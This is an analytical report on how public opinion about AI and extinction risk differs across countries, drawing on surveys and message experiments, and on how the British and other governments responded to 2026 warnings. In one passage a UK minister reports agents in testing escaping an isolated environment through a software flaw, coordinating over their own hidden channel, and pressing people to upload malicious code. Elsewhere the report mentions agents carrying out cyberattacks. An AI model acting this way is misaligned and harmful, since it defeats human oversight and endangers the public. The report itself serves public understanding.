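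Brazil is the hardest country to reconcile with that claim. Brazilians were among the most concerned people in both of Pew's surveys, yet Public First found them among the most optimistic about what AI will do for society. The *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), by the American polling company Morning Consult, also reports high net trust in AI brands across South America, with distrust almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries.

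Online sampling might explain part of the contradiction, if Public First and Morning Consult interviewed Brazilians online. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since concerned Brazilians outnumbered excited ones by nearly five to one in Pew's 2025 survey. The questions also differed, and a Brazilian worker might trust ChatGPT and expect AI to help the economy but still feel uneasy about its spread into daily life. Pew's result is the better guide to worry because its question was about concern and its interviewers also reached people who are seldom online. That result suggests that worry about AI is not uniquely Western.

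Egypt and the Palestinian territories are exceptions of another kind. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already feel a lot of stress and worry may carry those feelings over to AI, but acknowledged that the data can't separate those feelings from feelings about AI itself. Gault also pointed to Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which would give Palestinians a specific reason to feel negatively about AI. Neither explanation involves fear of human extinction, so the results from these two places are weak evidence that such fear is common outside the West.

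The claim fits Japan better. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 28% of Japanese adults were mainly concerned about AI. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this, since 53% had heard a lot about AI, the largest share in the survey. Morning Consult also found that trust in AI companies was rising in Japan as more people used their products. But more than half of Japanese adults told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, so Japan looks ambivalent rather than calm. Concern among young Japanese people has also been rising.

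South Korea had the lowest share of people mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, and excited people still outnumbered concerned people there in 2026. But APN reports that 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, the same share as in Australia and more than in the United States (71%). In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. South Koreans were also the most likely to think that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor (54%, compared with 46% of Americans).

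South Koreans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI's economic effects, though few are mainly concerned about its use in daily life. They may think AI's benefits outweigh the job losses, or that other people will lose their jobs. A single general question about worry will miss this pessimism, and a ranking based on expectations about jobs would put South Korea beside the United States.

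The claim is fair on average in comparisons with Asia and Africa, but it is wrong about Brazil, and South Korea fits it only on some questions. The division between rich and poor countries that Pew and GZERO Media describe doesn't fit much better, since Japan and South Korea are rich and Brazil is not.

### Loss of control and the September warnings

Pew's question about daily life and Gallup's questions about feelings measure general attitudes, which were a poor guide to how much extreme risk people perceived in Spain. The same could be true in Nigeria, India or Vietnam, so people's optimism there about AI's effect on society is not good evidence that they dismiss extreme risk.

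Public First's June survey comes closest to measuring concern about extreme AI risk outside the West. According to GZERO Media, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Nine of the 15 countries surveyed are outside the West, but GZERO Media reports this finding only for all 15 combined. Respondents in Canada and the United States, the two countries most negative about AI, may have raised this fear much more often than those in Nigeria or India.

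In one of Gallup's test interviews in South Africa, a participant who proudly called ChatGPT a 15th employee of the company also said, "This thing is gonna kill us", explaining that it knows how people think and where they are weak. Gallup had asked about hopes and worries, without mentioning death or extinction. The interview shows that someone who benefits from AI at work can also be afraid of it, though not how common that fear is.

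Neither Pew's survey of 25 countries nor Public First's survey of 15 includes China. This is a serious gap because China's AI companies are the main rivals of the American ones, and China has more people than the United States and the European Union combined.

The evidence on change over time is also about general attitudes. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth round of an annual survey that now covers 32 countries, describes a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and little movement since. In Britain, the share of people naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction also jumped over that period. Some international figures still show a gradual rise in anxiety. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says the share of people made nervous by AI products had risen to 52% in 2025.

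Chalfant contrasts Washington, where people "can't stop talking about AI doom scenarios", with a more relaxed mood abroad. The contrast may be real, but the evidence for each side comes from a different time. The talk in Washington peaked in September, while Gallup probably finished most or all of its interviews in the 37 countries before the warnings, so its results don't show how people there reacted to them.

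If Gallup repeats its questions in 2027, the two rounds will show whether worry about AI grew in countries such as Brazil, Egypt and India. That worry could be about jobs. To find out whether concern about extreme risk had also grown, Gallup would need to add a question about AI escaping human control or killing people.

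## Experiments on what makes people worry

A clear rise in concern between two polls would not prove that warnings caused it, because other events happen in between. Within a few months in 2026, Americans heard about the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation, the quarrel between company leaders and plans for new data centres. Experiments can separate these influences. They suggest that reading about extinction makes people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause it. But most took place in the United States, so they provide little evidence on whether warnings work equally well elsewhere.

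### How a survey experiment works

In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and then ask everyone the same questions. A *control group* usually sees no message. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, earlier opinions of AI and even characteristics that nobody measured. If the people who read about extinction give more worried answers than the control group, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the message must have caused it.

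An ordinary poll can't establish what makes people worry about AI. People who followed Coxon's resignation closely are probably more worried than people who missed it, but they may have followed it because they were already worried.

A panel's general tendency to overstate or understate worry cancels out when an experiment compares groups, as it does when a repeated poll compares two dates. The results can still overstate a message's effect if panel members react to messages more strongly than other people do.

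### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. Six days after Coxon resigned, Lennard (2026) repeated this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centres and military uses of AI.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives draw people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

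Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P-values upwards.

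| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
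| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occurred | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five alarming headlines in a row made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating.

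The effect is also harder to interpret because the question was slightly unclear. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and the researchers came to suspect that this wording mixed different judgements. After reading the headlines, someone could be convinced that AI might one day be able to kill everyone without thinking it any more likely that it will.

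The evidence on distraction is mostly reassuring. Only one of the seven results for present harms suggests it, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment that the third did not reproduce. People also still rated present harms well above existential ones on capability and likelihood. They rated the two about equally on impact, which is odd given that existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they couldn't rate an event's impact without also considering whether they believed it would happen.

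These experiments tested individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, points out that extinction warnings might still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one AI bill to write has to choose which risks to address.

Hoes and Gilardi report one combined result for the Britons and Americans in their second experiment, and separate results would have helped little in comparing the two countries. Comparing two halves of a sample doubles the margin of error, and the published figures imply that the effects in the two countries would have had to differ by roughly 0.6 points on the ten-point scale to rule out chance. No effect in the table is that large. The experiment is therefore fair evidence about the two publics together, but it provides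 almost no evidence about whether Britons react to such headlines as Americans do.

### The weakest message of six

A test from the following year seems to show the opposite. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked last. All 1,063 respondents lived in the United States and answered online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

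The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message just over three times on average, in different combinations. Messages that people often chose as most compelling and rarely as least compelling scored highest.

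Jobs had the highest average, and the three messages about children were the most consistent. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results by calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The messages that competed with each other were chosen at random, but the test had no control group and didn't measure worry before and after. The scores are also purely relative, so some theme would have come last even if every respondent had found all 18 messages alarming. The test is good evidence that extinction is a worse opening for an American petition than jobs or children. It doesn't show that extinction messages leave people unmoved, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that such messages do move people.

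Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. The first reason fits their results poorly. In focus groups, the theme of children repeatedly reminded people of teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, which is surely a reminder of death, and messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction. The third reason is more convincing, since most people know a child or have a job.

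The researchers also drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, yet people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These results make it plausible that jobs and children would also outrank extinction in Europe. But the five-country survey did not include the message test, so the ranking of themes comes only from Americans.

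### Believing in a danger and acting on it

In the same month as the message test, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll said AI was likely to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of the 1,770 adults polled thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. It may seem strange that the danger of extinction, which most people in the poll thought likely, did worst of the six reasons to act in the message test.

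The two results are compatible because the message test made people choose between dangers, while the poll did not. A mother who thinks AI could kill everyone and also worries about her son's chatbot would count towards the poll result, but in the message test she would probably pick the chatbot. It is also much easier to see what a petition about chatbots would achieve than what one about extinction would.

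Extinction's last place probably reflects low salience more than low concern. Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including their five-country survey, which is no lower than concern about jobs. This is consistent with the American voters in 2026 who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.

### Company leaders and the Hugging Face attack

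The message test is also more than a year old, and which dangers seem abstract to people can change. Engagious, an American research firm, saw such a change in its *dial tests*, in which people register their reactions moment by moment while listening to a script, in the summer of 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a script in the first round, in late July, argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

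For the second round in August, the firm replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

This was not a randomised experiment. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. A focus group is also too small to measure public opinion. Still, the first round closely matches YouGov's finding that worry about extinction had grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. Warnings from technology executives may persuade one side of American politics much more than the other. If so, the same warnings could have different effects in countries where attitudes to those executives follow party lines less closely.

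Coxon was a different kind of messenger, a researcher who gave up a job to speak. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans, found that fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising perceived risk. Giving up a job should make a warning more credible, since it is a personal sacrifice. But people who already expect disaster are more inclined to find a warning credible, so the link between credibility and perceived risk may partly run the other way.

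In Britain, Diffusion ran dial tests of five policy messages alongside its December 2025 survey. The messages that did best named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a plan did well while people listened, but their ratings fell sharply once people had time to reflect. Concrete messages did better in both the British and American tests, but Diffusion tested policy proposals on subjects such as copyright and worker protection, not warnings of extinction. The horror that Engagious recorded may also fade when people have time to reflect.

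### Job scenarios in eleven countries

Outside the United States, experiments have more often been about work. Sacchi and Buzzelli describe a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They date it to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. Both dates are well before the warnings, and they present the survey as a baseline.

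Respondents considered scenarios in which AI in the workplace had different effects on jobs and profits. Support for strict rules was highest when workers lost their jobs and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs also appeared. People on the left wanted stricter rules overall, but the scenarios changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters reacted as much as other voters.

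A majority in every country surveyed supported an independent regulator, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. British support could therefore rise by less than 20 percentage points, so a smaller rise there than in Italy in a repeat survey would not mean that Britons cared less about the warnings.

A little evidence suggests that messages about jobs have similar effects in Britain and the United States. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in both countries in which people who read that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. But job loss is a familiar idea in both countries, and reactions to warnings about extinction may depend more on who gives them.

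### One message and weeks of news

Most experiments measure opinion within minutes of a single message. Research on political persuasion has generally found that such effects shrink over the following days or weeks, so the effect a month later may have been smaller than the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi measured. News coverage and conversation can counteract this decline by repeating the warning. But coverage in September 2026 also included Jensen Huang and Donald Trump dismissing the danger, and people bored by the subject could ignore the coverage, which participants in an experiment can't easily do.

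By 2024 many participants, including those in the control groups, must have already come across the extinction warnings of 2023, so the experiments could not measure how a first warning affected them. The 2024 headlines and 2025 messages also predate the warnings from Anthropic's own researchers in September 2026.

A longer and more personal argument may have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the public. The survey had no control group, and some people may have given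 the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. British polling from 2023 fits this pattern, since concern jumped after the first wave of warnings and did not change measurably after the second. If newcomers react most, the warnings of September 2026 should have changed the most minds in countries where people had heard least about extreme AI risk, provided that the news reached them.

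## What governments, campaigners and the press did in each country

Extreme AI risk reached politics outside the United States in the autumn of 2026, most clearly in Britain. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways humans could not be sure of controlling. This doesn't necessarily mean that voters had pushed him to say so. Governments can act on the advice of a few experts when most people aren't thinking about an issue, and they can take years to respond when the public is worried.

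When reporters asked President Trump in September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any". Some members of Congress proposed new rules the same week, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

### Britain before the warnings

British officials had been interested in extreme AI risk for more than three years. In early 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and that November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

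*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes Britain's later change in emphasis as part of a wider retreat. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI ethics. Soon afterwards, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also kept delaying AI legislation while publishing a plan to use AI to help the economy.

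The institute's new name is weak evidence that officials cared less about extreme risk, because the subjects it dropped, bias and free speech, are not extreme risks. Dropping them may even have left the institute more time for dangerous capabilities. The lack of legislation is stronger evidence. While ministers delayed, Britons were becoming more negative about AI, and by December 2025 a large majority preferred stronger laws to voluntary guidelines. A year later the government had still not introduced an AI bill. The worried public clearly got little of what it asked for, though people wanted those laws mainly because of deepfakes, privacy and similar concerns, and much less because of extinction.

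The government's first big statement of the autumn came on 7 September, the day before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described several incidents from the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. One agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of agents had set up their own communication channel and coordinated over several days. Some had tried to get people to upload malicious code to the internet. One of the incidents had happened at the AI Security Institute.

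Narayan also said that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that ordinary security measures would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But he told Parliament that if AI's capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling it, this could pose a significant risk to public safety. He pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

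This statement came before Coxon's resignation, so it can't have been a reaction to the resignation or to any public alarm that followed. The British government was already worried about losing control of AI because of the summer's incidents.

### MPs, peers and campaigners

The best known British proposal on extreme risk also came too early to be a reaction to Coxon's resignation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives ordinary MPs a short slot, booked in advance, to argue for a new law. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating *superintelligence*, which usually means AI that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. On the same day, Perrigo (2026) described bills with this aim in Britain and the United States in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent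 AI*.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, published their letter. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

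Seventy signatories is a respectable number for an idea that would have sounded like science fiction to most politicians a few years earlier, but it is only about 5% of the members of the two houses. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats who signed did so as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their parties to a ban. The signatures are evidence about legislators, whom ControlAI lobbies directly, and not about their constituents.

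The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. Bills introduced this way rarely become law without government support. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government still had no timetable for its own AI law.

Two parliamentary committees also called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, did so in the week after Coxon's resignation. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presented this call as following a market panic over extinction, but the committee must have done nearly all the work earlier, since parliamentary inquiries take months. Most of its recommendations were also about issues other than extinction. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer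 MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to check their systems for harm and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators.

The second committee came much closer to addressing extreme risk. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law on AI safety. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse to let the institute test a model before release and need not report a dangerous incident. The government has no specific power to halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. The committee was also concerned about "irreversible release",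 in which a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

The next day Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was due to open a Commons debate on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. It may not have been the first, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced that Lake would make the same demands in a debate on the evening of 26 October. Perhaps the October debate was postponed, or had a different formal subject.

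Before the November debate, Lake cited an engineer, evidently Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and warned of an existential threat within the decade. So the American warnings reached the House of Commons, and an MP used them to argue for a law. Sobel's bill, the human rights report and Narayan's first statement would very probably have appeared without these warnings.

### Ministers in September and October

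The government's first answers were cautious. On 11 September Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the ControlAI letter, asked what Britain was discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. The Foreign Office replied in writing on 28 September. It described an approach in which existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and cited the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts, but did not mention superintelligence.

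Burnham was more ambitious on AI abroad than at home. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that he was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. A day later, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported Burnham's view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. At the Labour Party conference that month, he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20.

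Narayan said at the same conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The argument doesn't work. Money can fix a shortage of data centres. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position in English copyright law. Developers who train a model on other people's work without permission risk a lawsuit from the owners, but those who pay for licences can train as powerful a model as they like. Even if Britain did ban training, the ban would not protect Britons from systems built in California or China.

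Even so, Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan wanted Britain to take a lead on the technology's threats after the extinction warnings. "Harden" is a computer security term, and most of what the government did that autumn was about computer security.

A second statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), shows this mixture. Published on 12 October, it begins with deepfake fraud, fake nude images and cyberattacks before turning to agents that act beyond their instructions. Government teams had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws across 18 departments. Ministers were also working on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and considering whether a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords should cover the risk of losing control of AI. A new taskforce would report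 to the prime minister.

The same statement confirmed one of the weaknesses that the business committee would list a month later. The institute had no legal power to demand access to AI models, so the government had to negotiate for it. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The talks had included a gathering of leading developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

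### Burnham's warning in November

Burnham's tone changed on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other Commons committees. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build better AI without human direction, known as *recursive self-improvement*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle he wanted all countries to accept, that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

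He proposed four "guardrails" for a G20 agreement that he called the Manchester Compact:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI, and cited £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences.

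This was about permanent loss of human control, which counts as extreme AI risk in the strict sense. The definition also includes human extinction, and two days later Narayan suggested that he was worried about that possibility, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

Burnham was unusually open about who had persuaded him, and published a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before the hearing. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, as believing that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they called themselves highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. The institute also said those techniques had "significant limitations",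 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The prime minister told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was necessary, according to the transcript Byrne published (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). "This intervention you are hearing today has come from those conversations", he said, and he also named the institute and other leaders as sources. He did not mention polls, letters from voters or protests in that exchange.

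The timing of the speech fits Burnham's account of why he gave it. British polls had shown widespread concern for at least a year without prompting a speech like this, and it came within a day or two of the letter and the calls. Burnham surely knew that regulating AI was popular, and he may not have listed all his motives, since a prime minister may well prefer to be seen following experts instead of polls. Experts and company leaders probably persuaded him to give the warning, and public opinion probably made it safe to do so.

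Despite his warning, Burnham hardly changed his policy on legislation. Asked about an AI bill, he said that common international principles should come first. The target for agreeing them is the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. Britain still has no law giving the institute the power to demand access to a model.

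A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, adding a more ordinary reason for urgency. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Narayan then advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks.

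That advice makes it harder to measure the effect of the September warnings on British opinion. A cyberattack on the benefits system directly affects far more people than a resignation in California. It also involves people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control, so it could make Britons more negative about AI without making them think extinction is more likely. If the government's large technology survey runs from November to March again, it will pick up the effects of both events together. Polls from late September to mid-November are better for isolating the effect of the warnings.

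### The European Union, France and Germany

The European Union's public messages changed over the autumn. Constantin reported that in the week of Coxon's resignation, the EU called for global rules on AI ahead of a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, they publicly stressed computing capacity and technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The European Commission was already planning very large computing centres, called AI "gigafactories".

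Public fear of AI was widespread in the larger EU countries by September, but it does not seem to have set the agenda in Dublin. That does not necessarily mean European leaders had lost interest in extreme risk within two months. The EU had less need than Britain to announce new rules because it already has the AI Act, which places special obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Leaders can also want more computing capacity and still take the risks seriously.

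France has put growth ahead of safety for some time. Its summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and it ended with promises of twelve-figure investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there. Kraus points out that France had changed its position before Trump returned to office. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. By then France had its own AI company to protect, Mistral, co-founded by a former minister. In September 2026, more than six in ten French people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a view far from the government's policy in 2023 and 2025. Events from those years can't show whether the warnings influenced the government.

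Germany signed the same joint paper in 2023, which argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. Germany has since changed its government, so the paper is a poor guide to how Berlin would respond to warnings in 2026. More recent signs of concern come from pollsters and from Bitkom, the digital industry association. Bitkom at least considers the subject respectable enough to report fears of extinction and near-unanimous support for an off-switch.

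### Canada, India and East Asia

Canada hosted the 2025 G7 summit, where leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus found that it never used the word "safety". Britain, France, Germany and the United States agreed to the same text, so it reflects the mood among governments that year more than any Canadian view. Canada has also had an AI safety institute, which signed an agreement to cooperate with the British one. Breese mentions reports that by October 2026 American companies' AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Canada, Australia and the United States. These reports gave Canadians and Australians a reason to worry about uncontrolled AI that didn't depend on forecasts.

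India hosted the summit after Paris, in Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names suggest how priorities had shifted, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security policy centre, describes India as mainly concerned with who gets access to the most advanced models and on what terms. But India had also issued guidance on AI's risks. Fewer than one in five Indians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, so a government that put access first was not going against public opinion.

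China publicly rejected the warnings while regulating some of the same dangers. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in response to Amodei's essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). His complaint was at least as much about rivalry with the United States as about fearmongering. The magazine also quotes Xi as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". The English wording could equally be a prediction that there is nothing to worry about or a statement of what China intends to ensure.

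Chinese policy before September supports the second reading. According to GCSP, a national standards body had created a special tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more, roughly the scale of the largest models. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extremely dangerous abilities before release. These decisions by officials and researchers don't show whether ordinary Chinese people worry about extinction.

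South Korea is the clearest example of a government that acted without much public alarm. People there were the least concerned about AI among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey. The country's AI law singles out high-performance systems by their computing power, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point. The law is fairly gentle, and some commentators called it far friendlier to innovation than the EU's. South Koreans' pessimism about jobs may also have contributed to the law, although a computing threshold for the largest models is not an obvious way to protect jobs.

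### Press and public attention

Constantin reported that, within days of the warnings, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI at one in ten over the next ten years. Breese wrote that Coxon's resignation had made the public widely aware of superintelligence. Coverage also spread well beyond the technology press. Stanisland Magazine, which mostly covers British rap and the arts, was reporting estimates of a 10–20% chance of extinction by 14 September, and a local newspaper in west Wales covered Lake's debate.

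Coverage of this kind shows that Britons had the chance to hear the warnings, but not how many paid attention, because most readers may skip a published story. In the United States, Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they had kept up with the companies' calls for a slower pace. Asking the same question in Britain would give better evidence of public attention than press coverage does.

Search data is another possible measure. Kraus used Google Trends to show that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release. The tool reports each term's popularity relative to its own peak, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than the number of people searching. It is therefore useful for dating a rise in interest but not for judging its size. A spike in British searches for "AI extinction" on 9 September could mean that a large part of the country was looking the subject up, or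 that a very rare search had briefly become slightly more common. People also search out of curiosity rather than worry.

Protests are harder to dismiss as curiosity because attending one takes time. PauseAI, a campaign group known for street demonstrations, depends on this kind of support much more than ControlAI, which uses letters from legislators. Turnout still has to be compared with the country's population. A few hundred people protesting outside an AI company's London office would show strong feeling among those who came, while the 29% of UK adults who told YouGov in December 2025 that they were very concerned would be about 16 million people. Nearly all of them could remain very concerned without ever attending a protest.

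## Why countries differ: political culture and other explanations

Countries differ widely in their views of AI in general but, at least in the West, much less in their views of extreme AI risk. Most proposed explanations therefore address negativity about AI in general. Pollsters have measured too few changes in concern about extinction to test any explanation of why it rises faster in one country than in another.

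Political culture means a country's lasting political attitudes and behaviour, such as how much people trust the government, how sharply they divide along party lines and how much regulation they expect. Differences between countries may instead be due to more concrete factors, such as data centres, chatbots and wages.

### Trust in government to regulate AI

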